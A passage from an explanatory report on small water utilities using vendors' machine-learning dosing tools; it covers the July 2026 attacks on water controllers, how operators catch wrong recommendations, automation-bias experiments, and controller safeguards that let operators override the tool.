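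The vendor may also go out of business or drop the product. With ordinary equipment, the effects tend to be gradual. When a manufacturer stops supporting a controller, it stops issuing security updates, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The controller keeps switching pumps, sometimes for years, but becomes easier to attack. A hosted model stops working the day the company turns off its servers. A sudden shutdown is safer in one way, because everybody notices it, but it leaves no time to relearn the old way of setting a dose.

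A utility can also wait for fixes to equipment that its vendor still supports. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, who now advises a security company, told NPR that utilities can't update controllers on demand (McLaughlin, 2026). He said that sometimes there is no fix, and when there is one, the manufacturer has to certify it and the plant may have to shut down to install it.

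### Help from a distance

Despite these drawbacks, a small utility could easily be worse off if it avoided outside connections altogether. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* lists the benefits of remote links for utilities with few staff. An employee can watch a distant tank and receive an alarm after hours, and a vendor can diagnose equipment without travelling to every site. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office, Hinchman (2026) likewise calls remote control helpful where a system's pipes and pumps are spread over a large area.

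An alarm is probably the most valuable of these. Suppose a fault stops the example plant at nine in the evening, when its 200 cubic metre tank is full and the town is using 25 cubic metres an hour. The tank runs dry at five in the morning, two hours before the first operator arrives. If the controller can send an alarm to a phone, the operator has eight hours to fix the fault or find someone who can.

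When a small utility needs help, the person it calls may well be the vendor or the integrator. Few places have a veteran like Georgia's Jerry Kemp to call, and fewer will as operators retire. At two in the morning, a vendor's chemist who can see the plant's readings might be the only person available who knows what to do about the river. The vendor may also see things the operator can't. If it serves five towns on the same river, a problem at the first gives the other four some warning.

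Some operators still think remote access isn't worth it. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he loves technology but has purposely kept remote access out of his wastewater system. He thinks keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. He may be right for a plant that is close to the operator's house and has several days of storage. The invented plant has only four hours of storage, so it would lose a lot by going without remote access.

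### The July 2026 attacks

In the summer of 2026, many American utilities discovered how much they relied on such links. On 26 and 27 July, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Most of the confirmed cases involved technology for remotely monitoring and controlling equipment, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). The attackers went after ordinary controllers, not machine-learning tools.

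By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, and Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* later put the number at a dozen or more. In August, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the first national figure. It had seen malicious activity aimed at more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) counts these systems as utilities, but one utility can own several exposed systems, and an attacker can target a system without getting in. US intelligence officials suspected Iran but had not reached a firm conclusion at the start of August, according to The Philadelphia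 Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026).

Operators could no longer monitor their equipment, and in some places they could no longer control it. According to the FBI and EPA, the harm to a utility depended on what the controller did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities tell customers to boil their water afterward. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, officials issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pump station failed overnight.

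Accounts of the overall harm differ somewhat. An alert from CISA (2026) on 30 July mentions boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", while SecureWorld reports that the agency said in August that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. Much depends on what counts as significant. Minnesota's technology agency counted a community as affected once investigators confirmed malicious activity in its equipment, whether or not service suffered. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, and an official there said all were operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). July's attacks therefore probably had no effect on most customers, and the burden fell mainly on utility staff.

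### Running by hand

Braham, Minnesota, resembles the invented plant more than any other town in the news. It has about 1,700 residents and two people in its public works department. On Monday 27 July, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. The attackers had shut down the controls for the well and the plant. For a time the town had only the water in its tower, so officials asked residents to use less.

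ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, citing CBS News, reports that the crew isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. McLaughlin says recovery took a couple of hours and that workers took manual control of the pump. Either way, Braham had time to spare because its tower usually holds two days' water, whereas the invented plant might have run dry before anyone arrived on Monday morning.

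The extra work continued after the plant restarted. A week later, Braham was still keeping it off the internet, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Mayor Nate George said that nobody could change the treatment "unless you are physically there inside the plant". He added that another employee or new security technology would strain the town's budget because state aid has stayed flat while costs rise.

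"Manual operation" can mean that the controller is out of action and people have to work the pumps and chemical feeds themselves, or that the plant can run but someone has to drive there to change anything. The mayor seems to have been describing the second situation. The invented plant could not keep up the first for long. Having someone there around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and its two operators normally work 80 between them. Each would have to work twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Driving in to make changes is more manageable. Two extra visits a night, at an hour each including the drive, would add 14 hours a week. That is still more than twice the time the operators would spend checking the dosing tool, and they would probably drop those checks first.

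Maple Plain, another Minnesota city, declared a local emergency on 27 July and ended it two days later. Its water plant staff used contingency procedures to keep the system running, and nobody lost service, according to the City of Maple Plain (2026). The response still required staff to monitor the system around the clock, and the city postponed a council meeting by a week so that employees and officials could concentrate on it (City of Maple Plain, *Press Release Cyber Security Incident*, 2026).

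Larger utilities coped more easily. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, kept its water system running until technicians restored communications on the Tuesday afternoon. Minot, North Dakota, which has about 47,000 people, ran its treatment plant by hand for about 16 hours after a separate attack in March 2026, according to an article on longform.social. Minot's plant already operates around the clock, but a plant staffed only during the day would have to find night operators during the emergency.

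DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) reports that a cyberattack cut off the township's remote monitoring of water and sewers but didn't interrupt service. This is the mildest kind of loss, but it would still have left the invented plant without its night alarm.

### One integrator, many customers

Water systems set up by the same vendor can share weaknesses, even though local systems mostly don't connect to one another. If an integrator installs the same equipment in the same way for thirty towns, a weakness in one system is likely to exist in all of them. Several victims of the July attacks had similar network set-ups provided by third parties, and the FBI and EPA warn that this can multiply an attacker's successes. These attacks complicate the Congressional Research Service's conclusion that a disrupted water system would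 affect only its own community, whereas an attack on electricity transmission lines could affect several states.

Small utilities are especially likely to share weaknesses in this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that many small and medium-sized utilities leave their security settings to contractors, some of whom have used default or weak passwords. CISA warned that operators, vendors and integrators had installed cellular modems that might not appear in a utility's records. At the invented plant, an integrator could have installed a modem years ago to avoid trips to the site, and its only employee who knew about the modem could have since left.

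Attacks in three Michigan towns show how hard it is to trace a problem to a shared supplier. Topping (2026) reports in *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems* that Algonac, Brown City and Alpena Township all suffered attacks involving cellular connections or remote controls, and that all three used the integrator UIS SCADA. No public evidence indicates that anyone compromised the integrator, and officials haven't publicly linked Algonac to the wider wave of attacks. The overlap may mean very little. If half the utilities in the area used UIS SCADA, three victims chosen at random would all be its customers one time in eight. It would be more useful to compare the attack rate among its customers with the rate among similar utilities that use another integrator.

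When a shared integrator fixes a weakness for one customer, it can also look for the same weakness at its other customers and fix it there. UIS SCADA proposed new modems for Algonac with firewalls and a list of approved connections, and the city approved the $8,850 upgrade. That price is modest for a plant treating 1.5 million gallons a day, but it would be a noticeable expense for a village with a few hundred customers. The village would also probably have to rely on the company quoting the price to tell it whether the price was fair.

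Repairs are delayed when many utilities need the same integrator at once. Suppose an integrator has three technicians, and twelve of its customers lose their controllers on the same weekend. If each repair takes half a day, including travel, the last customer waits two days. Braham's tower might just last that long, but the invented plant's tank would not. *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing organisation, acknowledges that utilities may need their integrators to recover, but advises against letting the integrator hold the only copy of a controller's program and backups. A utility that has its own copy and someone who has practised restoring it might not have to wait for the integrator.

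### What carries over to machine-learning tools

The July attacks don't show how often vendors' machine-learning tools fail or whether attackers are interested in them. Refusing such tools doesn't protect a plant either, since many utilities already had the kind of equipment that was exposed. An advisory tool that sends data out through a well-configured gateway may add very little risk, but if the vendor installs another modem that nobody records, it adds the same sort of weakness that attackers looked for in July.

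Losing a controller is also more serious than losing a tool that only gives advice. In Braham, the pump stopped. If the invented plant's tool went offline, the coagulant pump would hold its last dose and the operators would have time to run a jar test. Losing a closed-loop tool would be more like what happened in Braham, though limits in the controller would help.

The problem of many customers sharing one set-up applies more directly here, and it doesn't require an attacker. A vendor might serve forty plants with one piece of software and release an update that mishandles cold water. On the first freezing night, all forty could get bad advice. Operators at each plant would see only a slightly odd number, but the vendor would be well placed to spot the pattern and withdraw the update.

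That kind of failure is harder to notice than most of the July failures, when operators often knew something was wrong because a pump had stopped or a screen had gone blank. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a closer parallel in a federal warning from 22 July. In earlier intrusions, altered controller programs could let equipment enter an unsafe state while the operators' displays looked normal. During the July wave, at least one organisation found altered programs after noticing discrepancies across several of its sites, according to the FBI and EPA. A town with one treatment plant has no second site to compare, so its operators would have to notice the problem from the water itself or from a reading inconsistent with the others.

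## Can an operator tell when a recommendation is wrong?

An operator can often tell when a recommendation is wrong, but rarely from the recommendation itself. A dose of 36 milligrams per litre looks the same on the vendor's web page whether the model is right, the turbidity meter is dirty or the vendor changed the software overnight. To catch an error, the operator has to compare the dose with something that doesn't depend on the same sensor or model.

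### What goes wrong, and what would reveal it

| What went wrong | What the operator sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the intake turbidity meter | A steady, plausible reading and a steady dose | A hand-held meter and a sample of river water |
| River conditions absent from the training data, such as ash | An ordinary dose, while the river looks strange | A jar test |
| Drift | A dose that seems reasonable every day | A log comparing recommendations with jar tests over several weeks |
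| A stronger or weaker coagulant | The usual dose | A jar test with the new product |
| A worn chemical pump | The right dose on both screens, and cloudier filtered water | Timing how fast the pump empties a measuring cylinder |
| A vendor update | A sudden change in the dose on a day when the river hasn't changed | The previous day's readings and dose, or the old fixed rule |

A dirty meter lens causes errors in both the old fixed rule and the tool, because both use the same reading. If a storm raises the river's turbidity from 30 to 80 but the meter still reads 30, the rule still gives 30 milligrams and the tool 36. An operator could detect the false reading in about five minutes by testing a jug of river water with a hand-held meter. A second meter after the filters would also reveal the problem, but only once badly treated water had reached it.

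A second sensor is useful only if its signal reaches somebody. In Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, Mike Karl describes a night in 2003 at a small water utility when a level sensor had drifted out of calibration and the pumps kept filling a full tank. A separate overflow switch worked, and SCADA displayed an alarm, but no one was watching the screen, and nobody had set up the alarm to stop the pumps or notify anyone off site. Karl found out when a homeowner rang about a roaring sound.

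Software handles missing sensor readings better than plausible but wrong ones, because it can easily detect a gap and allow for it but has no such warning when a dirty meter gives a plausible number. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) presents a model that predicts how a treatment plant will respond to different control plans. In the paper's two years of records from a full-scale plant, 43% of the values were missing. Simulated sensor outages in the readings leading up to a forecast raised the forecast's error by at most 10%.

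A worn pump can also mislead operators, even when the recommendation is correct. At 36 milligrams per litre, the invented plant's pump should feed 1,800 grams an hour. If wear has cut its output by 20%, the water gets 1,440 grams an hour, or 28.8 milligrams per litre, while both screens still show 36. The plant's records then pair a dose of 36 with the results of a smaller one, and the vendor trains next year's model on those records. When the utility replaces the pump, the model's doses will be too high.

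The jar test is the broadest of these checks because it uses the actual river water and coagulant. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal*, a review, describes a dosing model with eight inputs, including temperature, acidity, turbidity and organic carbon. If each input independently had a 1% chance of being wrong on a given day, at least one would be wrong on about 8% of days. An operator can't test eight sensors by hand every morning, but one jar test shows whether the resulting dose works, whichever sensor is at fault. However, the same review describes the test as slow, expensive, prone to human error and highly sensitive to changes in the river water.

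### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose the operators run one jar test a day and count the tool as wrong if its dose differs from the jar test's by more than 5 milligrams. They find no errors in 30 days. How good is the tool?

If the tool were wrong on a fraction *p* of days, the chance of 30 days in a row without an error would be (1 − *p*)^30. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 9.5%. Thirty daily checks that find no errors therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 10%, with 95% confidence. For *n* such checks, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and 3/*n* is a good approximation unless *n* is small.

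Storms are more important, and there are fewer of them. If the invented plant has twelve storms in a year and the tool gets all twelve right, the upper limit on its error rate in storms is about 22%. The shortcut gives 25%, slightly too high. A tool that fails in one storm out of five would still have a 7% chance of getting all twelve right. If the tool gets one of the twelve wrong, error rates as high as 34% remain plausible. Ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 storms without an error, or about five years. The vendor retrains this model every January, so the operators would never see 59 storms with the same version.

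Even these limits are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the checks are independent. Checks made on thirty mornings when the river is calm are closer to one long test under a single set of conditions.

A big city drawing on the same river would get the same twelve storms a year, so having more staff wouldn't give it more storms to check the tool against. A vendor with forty plants on different rivers could collect data on 480 storms a year. If the tool handled all of them well, the vendor could rule out an average error rate above about 0.6%. But a low average could hide one plant with unusual water where the tool often fails.

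Operators can learn faster by recording the difference between the tool's dose and the jar test's, instead of marking each day right or wrong. If that difference normally has a standard deviation (a measure of typical scatter) of 3 milligrams, the uncertainty in its average over nine independent days is 1 milligram, so a consistent bias of 2 milligrams begins to stand out. Switching to the stronger coagulant in the earlier example made the recommended dose 6 milligrams too high, which would be obvious within a few days. This method is good at finding drift and changed chemicals, because they tend to shift the error in the same direction every day, but it is little help with a tool that works well until the river floods.

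### What false alarms do to attention

Some tools monitor the plant's readings and raise an alarm when something looks abnormal. Operators still have to check these alarms, because real upsets are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false ones.

Suppose a tool checks a water plant for upsets every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and an upset is present in five of those hours. The tool detects 95% of upsets and wrongly flags 2% of normal hours. In a year it raises about 175 false alarms and fewer than five true ones, so about one alarm in 38 is real. Operators get a false alarm roughly every two days and a true one about every eleven weeks.

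About 100 of the false alarms come between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., when nobody is at the plant. If each requires an hour's trip, the two operators spend about 100 hours a year driving out to find nothing wrong. An operator who assumed every alarm was false would be right 97% of the time, so it would not be surprising if the two stopped going.

Three industry participants interviewed for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) had begun to ignore emails from a commercial anomaly detector because of false alerts. *Urban water system safety*, a study of water control rooms based on interviews, questionnaires and observation, found that floods of alarms were common at one site. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly with agencies in several other countries, warns that alarm errors can distract operators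 and lead to further mistakes.

Published accuracy figures can make the problem look smaller than it is. *Improving SIEM for Critical SCADA Water Infrastructures Using Machine Learning* (2019) compared six algorithms for detecting anomalies in a water system, and the best was 94% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of normal hours would raise about 525 false alarms a year at the invented plant. The paper warns that false positives could mislead operators.

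For half of the alarms to be real, the vendor would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05%. One way is to raise an alarm only after two abnormal hours in a row. If errors were independent from hour to hour, this would leave only three or four false alarms a year and still catch about 90% of upsets that last two hours. But a dirty lens gives a bad reading every hour until someone cleans it, so these errors are not independent. Waiting also lets the plant produce another 50 cubic metres of suspect water before anyone hears about it.

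*DAICS* (2020) describes an anomaly detector for industrial control systems that technicians can correct. If a change to the plant's equipment triggers false alarms, a technician can mark them as false and the software adjusts. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, but the technician has to recognise that the alarm is false. At a small utility, the operator may not know about the change if an integrator made it while the operator was out repairing a main.

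### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence that contradicts it. No published experiment appears to have given water operators wrong recommendations and counted how many operators followed them; the industry publishes acceptance rates instead.

In Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, two engineers at Jacobs, a large engineering firm, report how often operators followed a tool's recommendations. In Woonsocket, Rhode Island, operators at first followed only about 40% of them. In Pima County, Arizona, they followed the recommended chlorine doses nearly 100% of the time. A rate near 100% could mean the tool is excellent or nobody is checking it. The Arizona plant complied with its permit throughout, so the tool was probably good in the conditions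 it had met so far. Knowing what operators did on days when the advice was bad would be more informative.

The closest evidence comes from simulated control rooms. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When valves leaked or stuck, or sensors failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen of them worked without help. The other 42 received diagnoses from an automated aid, which for some students also listed the necessary actions or offered to carry them out. The experimenters told these 42 students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before acting. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

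In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of 42 students (43%) followed a diagnostic aid's wrong diagnosis. Without the aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Failure to check the readings explains only some of the errors, because 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. The researchers suspected that many had looked at the numbers without taking them in. After a second experiment with 88 students, they concluded that people may also notice a contradiction and dismiss it. At a water plant, an operator's initials beside "turbidity checked" don't prove that the operator compared the reading with the dose.

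The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults, compared with about 91% for students without it. Even with the nineteenth fault included, the aided students averaged about 18.6 correct diagnoses out of 19, and the others about 17.3. A dosing tool could similarly improve average results and still be dangerous if its errors come during storms, when the wrong dose does the most harm.

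Warnings alone don't seem to be enough, and experience with one kind of failure may not prepare operators well for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a similar simulation. During training, some saw the aid fail to raise alarms, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who saw the failures relied less on the alarms afterwards but were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. By analogy, operators who have seen the vendor's modem drop out may still trust a wrong dosing recommendation.

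Effort also affects whether people correct wrong recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The extra work in a labelling task is presumably small compared with running a jar test.

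Good advice can also fail to help when the operator most needs it. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected faults early and listed the recovery steps. This group reacted and recovered faster than a group with only on-screen procedures in two simpler faults. In the third, which set off a flood of alarms, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did no better on the other measures. The experiment didn't test wrong advice, and with about 21 people in each of these groups, it could have missed a modest benefit.

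### From students to a lone operator

Certified operators should do better in some ways than the students Manzey tested. They know the plant, are responsible for the water, and can test it. On most mornings they also have hours to decide, whereas the students typically diagnosed a fault in less than half a minute when they had the aid.

Some evidence suggests that operators may be able to tell when a recommendation is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four of the latter used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. The studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the other studies that found bias paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend.

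But expertise doesn't always protect people from bad recommendations. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. An automated aid improved the pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid, like a dosing tool, recommended a response rather than only identifying the problem.

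A lone operator also has disadvantages that none of these experiments reproduced. The operator has no colleague to ask, and a burst main can interrupt the jar test. The tool may have been right on several hundred mornings, not just 18 times in two hours. The 43% figure from Manzey's experiment is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many operators would follow a bad dose. The finding that people can look at the right readings and miss the conflict is more likely to apply to operators, since it happened even to students whom the experimenters had just trained and warned.

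### Would explanations solve the problem?

One popular proposal is that the tool should show the reasons for each recommendation. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a review of research on one type of treatment, supports this because an operator in a regulated plant has to be able to verify within a shift that a recommendation is physically sound and won't break the permit. Researchers at the University of Bristol go further, saying that their anomaly detector for water systems, which explains its alarms, gives operators "clear insights and enhanced confidence". However, greater confidence is an improvement only when the tool is right.

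A common method called SHAP takes the difference between today's recommendation and the model's average recommendation, and divides it among the inputs. At the invented plant, the average dose might be 28 milligrams. On the cold morning, low temperature adds 6 and turbidity adds 2, so the recommended dose is 36. An operator who knows that this river needs more coagulant in the cold will find that sensible.

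Suppose the river's turbidity is 80 but the dirty meter still reads 30. The explanation doesn't change. It accurately describes how the model handled the reading, but the reading is wrong. The explanation also stays the same when the plant switches to a stronger coagulant, if the product's strength isn't one of the model's inputs.

A list of the readings used to calculate the dose, with the time of each, would be more useful. An operator who has just walked past a brown river would probably question a turbidity reading of 30. To flag unfamiliar conditions, the vendor could also show how many past days had similar readings. If there were none, the operator would know to run a jar test. This display would still fail after a wildfire if the plant had no sensor for whatever the ash had changed.

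Explanations seem to help people find the cause of an alarm. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) examined 53 real failures in devices that control heating and airflow in buildings, and the explanations pointed to the right cause in 51. *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) used a water treatment test system with 51 signals, some of which the experimenters attacked. The software's top five suspects included the true target 95% of the time. In one attack on a sensor, its top two suspects were nearby valves, so an operator who checked them would still have been in the right part of the plant.

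In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect such systems and found that interviewees often struggle to work out what caused an alarm. The researchers also found low trust in vendors' technology, and suggest that vendors run interactive pilot projects to earn that trust.

The evidence that explanations help people judge a recommendation is much weaker. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) reports an experiment in which people who saw good explanations did not perform significantly better than people who saw none. The quality of the AI's predictions made more difference. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe tested a decision aid for equipment maintenance and found that disclosing its rationale had no significant effect on reliance, trust or workload. Either experiment could have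 missed a small effect.

Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgement. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found three studies in which clinicians received explanations based on tables of patient data. All three linked explanations to greater trust, but two warned that using them badly could lead clinicians to trust the AI too much or too little.

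*Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, another review, recommends checking explanations against what engineers know about the treatment process. It also cautions that LIME, a widely used alternative to SHAP, can give different results depending on how it samples the data. The advice is sensible, but following it depends on what the operator already knows. An operator who doesn't know why cold water needs more coagulant may be convinced by an explanation that a more knowledgeable colleague could use to catch an error.

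### Operators who know their plant

Many operators would say they already catch bad advice because they know their plant. An April guest column in Water Online (2026) calls it understandable that veterans distrust algorithms that contradict decades of "gut feel". The column treats this distrust as an obstacle to adopting AI, but it is also a safeguard. An operator with twenty years on one river might know that it turns brown three hours after rain in the hills. That knowledge is a good check on a recommendation because it doesn't come from the sensors or the model.

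Experienced operators are best able to spot a wrong recommendation in conditions they have seen before. A first wildfire upstream is as new to them as it is to the model, although they are more likely than the model to detect that something has changed. Experienced people may also stick to their first judgement, which means rejecting good advice when that judgement is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites an earlier finding that less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed.

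Woonsocket's operators initially declined about 60% of the tool's recommendations, and the engineers from Jacobs don't report how many of those were wrong. The plant still cut its use of the chemical by 15%, so at least some of the advice was probably worth taking. A utility could check its operators' judgment by running a jar test on mornings when they disagree with the tool. This would take less time than testing every day, but it would miss errors that the tool and the operator share.

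### When the experience retires

If a plant has two operators and each has the usual 8% chance of leaving in any year, there is a 12% chance that both will have left within five years and a 32% chance within ten.

The successors may lack the knowledge Karl needed on the night the tank overflowed. He had been in the job for less than six months, and the operations manager was also new. They had to work out how long the system could run with the pumps off, and how low the tank could fall before the town lost pressure or its reserve for fighting fires. Karl found construction documents but nothing that explained the operating levels.

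The engineers from Jacobs argue that machine learning helps with this. They say a model trained on years of the plant's own records preserves a veteran's knowledge after the veteran leaves, and new staff can use it from their first day. This is partly right. If a veteran found by trial and error that cold, muddy water needed 45 milligrams, the model can suggest that as a sensible starting dose, which is much better than a guess.

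The records used to train a model contain the dose an operator chose but usually not the reason for it. Suppose a veteran operator used 45 milligrams on certain spring mornings because a reservoir upstream had opened its gates. The model can learn only that high doses went with certain readings. If the reservoir changes its schedule after the veteran leaves, the new operator won't know why the tool's recommendation might be wrong. The veteran could have disagreed with the model, but now nobody at the plant can tell when the veteran's past choices no longer apply. Interviews like those the Water Research Foundation recorded with Jerry Kemp in Georgia can preserve some of the reasons, if someone arranges them before the operator leaves.

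Using a tool doesn't necessarily stop people from learning. When Manzey and colleagues took the aid away, the students diagnosed faults at least as well as they had before using it. This result applies to diagnosis, not to their ability to control the system by hand. However, all of them had learned to diagnose faults without the aid and then used it for only two hours. An operator who learns the job with the dosing tool already in place hasn't first learned to work without it.

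In *Building The Augmented Operator*, Newton urges managers to train operators to question a model's output. One simple way to do this would be for new operators to write down their own dose estimate before opening the vendor's page, then run a jar test when the two numbers are far apart. For the first few months, their estimates would often be worse than the tool's, and they would learn most by comparing those estimates with a veteran's. That requires the newcomer to start before the veteran leaves, so the town would have to pay three operators for a while instead of two.

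## Can an operator override the tool and run the plant without it?

An operator who spots a bad dose must be able to change it. During the day, operators at the invented plant can simply ignore the vendor's tool, because it only gives advice. If the board let the tool set doses itself at night, when nobody is at the plant, overriding it would depend on what the integrator built into the controller and how quickly someone at home could respond.

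### The right and the means

Operators generally have the right to override. The Pennsylvania Code's *Process control decisions* says an operator must make all decisions about the treatment process, whether on site, remotely, through approved written procedures or through a programmed controller. Wisconsin goes further by requiring a manual override at unattended plants.

The right to override the tool is of little use without a login that has the necessary permission. Integrators often set up SCADA so that operators with ordinary accounts can see a dose but not change it, and the only person who knows the administrator's password may be the integrator or an operator who has retired. The control also has to work when the internet is down. If the button that pauses the tool is on the vendor's web page, operators can't use it when the modem loses its signal. Someone who knows how to run the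 plant by hand also has to be awake and close enough to act.

Operators at the hypothetical plant could test the login and the dose control in ten minutes by unplugging the gateway that connects the plant to the vendor, logging in with an ordinary account and trying to change the dose.

### Safeguards in the plant's own controller

CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in industrial equipment says that any process using AI should be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. It urges caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. An integrator can build most of the protection into the plant's own controller, as long as the vendor's number arrives there as a request that the controller's program can check before passing the number to the pump. If the vendor's gateway writes directly to the pump's setting, the program can't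 check the number first.

The simplest check is a hard limit. Suppose the controller accepts coagulant doses only between 15 and 70 milligrams per litre. It would block a dose of 360 caused by a misplaced decimal point in 36, but it would allow a dose of 70 when 30 is right. A tighter limit would keep the tool within 10 milligrams per litre of the dose given by the old fixed rule. At a turbidity of 30, the rule gives a dose of 30, so the controller would accept doses from 20 to 40.

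The tighter limit relies on the turbidity meter. If the river's turbidity is 80, the rule should give a dose of 55. But if a dirty meter reads 30, the controller will reject any dose above 40, even if the tool has detected the muddy water from other sensors. The integrator also has to choose how the controller handles a requested dose outside the limits. The controller could cap it at 40, but a request for 360 is a sign that something is broken. It is probably safer for the controller to ignore the request, use the old rule and raise an alarm.

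Limiting how fast the dose can change gives operators time to respond to an error. For example, the controller might change the dose by at most 1 milligram every five minutes. If the tool wrongly jumps from 30 to 40, the pump takes 50 minutes to get there, and an alarm set at 5 milligrams above the rule sounds halfway. The same limit slows a correct increase in a real storm, when going from 30 to 55 would take about two hours. Too little coagulant is usually more dangerous than too much, so the integrator might let the dose rise faster than it falls.

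Neither limit helps when the vendor's signal stops, because the last number the controller received still looks reasonable. For this the controller needs a timer:

1. The vendor's server sends a counter along with each dose, and the counter goes up by one every minute.
2. Whenever the counter changes, the controller restarts a ten-minute timer.
3. If the timer runs out, the controller drops the vendor's number, applies the old rule and sends an alarm.

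Without the counter, the controller couldn't distinguish a frozen dose of 36 from a steady one. The counter has to come from the server that runs the model, since a counter generated by the gateway would keep counting after the server failed.

A timer still misses the problem when the modem drops out and the server keeps calculating from an old turbidity reading. The server can send back the reading it used so that the controller can compare it with the current one. If the server used 30 and the meter reads 80, the controller switches to the old rule.

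An operator should have to return control to the tool manually. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* rule allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically if the restart is manual. The same principle suits a dosing tool. If the tool resumed control automatically, an unreliable modem could make the dose switch back and forth between 30 and 36 all night.

The last safeguard is a switch on the pump's panel, usually marked hand, off and auto. In the hand position, the pump runs at whatever speed the operator sets on a dial, regardless of the controller. The switch works even when the internet, the SCADA screen and the controller have all failed, as long as the pump has power. But it bypasses the limits and the timer, and the pump no longer adjusts to the flow. A pump feeding 1,500 grams an hour gives a dose of 30 milligrams per litre at a flow of 50 cubic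 metres an hour, and 60 if the flow drops to 25.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | A wildly wrong dose | A plausible wrong dose | Nothing |
| Limit on the rate of change | A sudden jump | Slow drift | Nothing |
| Timer | A lost signal or a frozen server | A working server with a bad model | A counter |
| Comparison of readings | Advice based on old data | A dirty meter | The reading behind each dose |
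| Switch on the pump | Almost any fault in the dose setting | Everything, until someone arrives | Nothing |

So a utility can have three of the five installed without the vendor's help if it has access to its controller's program and an integrator to change it. It can also add a cruder timer that checks whether the gateway responds, which would detect a failed modem but not a failed server.

The old rule also needs to be kept up to date. After the plant switched to a coagulant that was 20% stronger, the correct dose on a day when the rule gives 30 was 25. If the tool has been setting the dose for a year, nobody may have updated the rule. Even a working timer would then return the plant to an outdated dose in the middle of the night.

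### A wrong chlorine setting at 2 a.m.

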